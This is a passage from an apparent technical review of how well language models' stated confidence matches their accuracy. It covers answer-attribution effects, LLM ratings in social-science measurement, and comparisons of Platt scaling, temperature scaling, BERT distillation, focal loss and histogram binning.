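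Part of the overconfidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. Confidence stated as a percentage was 18 points higher on average when the prompt presented an answer as the model's own than when it presented the same answer as the user's. For confidence expressed in phrases such as "very high", the difference was 27 points. Presenting the answer as the user's lowered the average ECE by 0.18 for percentages and 0.26 for phrases. This change in the prompt needs no training or labels, but it leaves some overconfidence.

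### Language models as measuring tools

Social scientists use language models to rate large numbers of texts, for example by scoring politeness from 0 to 100. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, show how poor calibration can distort research that uses these ratings. GPT-5-nano rated whether sentences from US Federal Reserve minutes favoured tighter or looser monetary policy. The estimated relation between policy stance and inflation was 0.086 with human ratings, 0.048 with the model's ratings, and 0.026 when the researchers kept only the model ratings with stated confidence above 90.

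They then tested corrections on nine datasets, counting a rating as correct if it fell within a set distance of the human rating. The table gives averages for four of the models. Confidence is the stated percentage, except for Qwen2.5, where it comes from the probabilities of the tokens in the rating.

| Model | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, Platt scaling | ECE, temperature scaling | Brier, uncorrected | Brier, Platt scaling | Brier, temperature scaling |
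|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.533 | 0.031 | 0.256 | 0.485 | 0.157 | 0.249 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.403 | 0.023 | 0.251 | 0.376 | 0.161 | 0.258 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.431 | 0.024 | 0.212 | 0.419 | 0.193 | 0.251 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.194 | 0.032 | 0.183 | 0.261 | 0.211 | 0.250 |

Platt scaling removed most of the error, but it squeezed the confidences into a narrow range around the overall accuracy, so they were of little use for selecting the more reliable ratings. Wang and colleagues therefore prefer temperature scaling, which they say has a better Brier score. In their table, however, Platt scaling has the better Brier score for every model.

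Temperature scaling has a Brier score of about 0.25 here, the same as a constant confidence of 0.5 would give, probably because many ratings were wrong more often than right. If a model's confidence is 0.9 but its accuracy is 0.25, raising T can lower the confidence towards 0.5 but never below it. Platt scaling can lower the confidence to 0.25 by subtracting a constant from the log-odds. It also preserves the order of the confidences if its multiplier is positive, so the narrow range suggests that the original confidences contained little information about which ratings were right.

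Wang and colleagues propose training BERT on the language model's ratings. If the language model's stated confidence in a rating is 80 per cent, that rating gets a target of 0.80 and the other possible ratings share the remaining 0.20. This resembles label smoothing with a different strength for each example. The method lowered GPT-5-nano's average ECE from 0.403 to 0.228 and its Brier score from 0.376 to 0.248. Platt scaling did much better on both measures, but fitting it requires human ratings.

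### Focal loss and histogram binning

Few studies have tested focal loss or histogram binning on language models. In the main direct test of focal loss, described earlier, Sumit and colleagues found that it made Qwen3-1.7B underconfident but improved the ranking of its answers. *Influences on LLM Calibration* (2025) instead uses focal loss to train separate models that estimate whether a language model's answer is right. Shen and colleagues consider training methods like focal loss hard to use with language models because they require substantial changes to an expensive training process.

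Binning the whole vocabulary is impractical. One-versus-rest binning for Gemma 2 would need about 256,000 tables, and in a million calibration tokens the average vocabulary entry would be the correct next token only about four times. Binning is more practical for a single number, such as the confidence in a complete answer. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (2024) applies equal-count binning to such scores within groups of questions and answers. The closest test in the results above is the scaling-binning method that Xie and colleagues fitted on Alpaca. It lowered the ECE slightly in three of the nine comparisons and raised it in five, but this is weak evidence of how binning would perform with calibration questions from the same source as the test.
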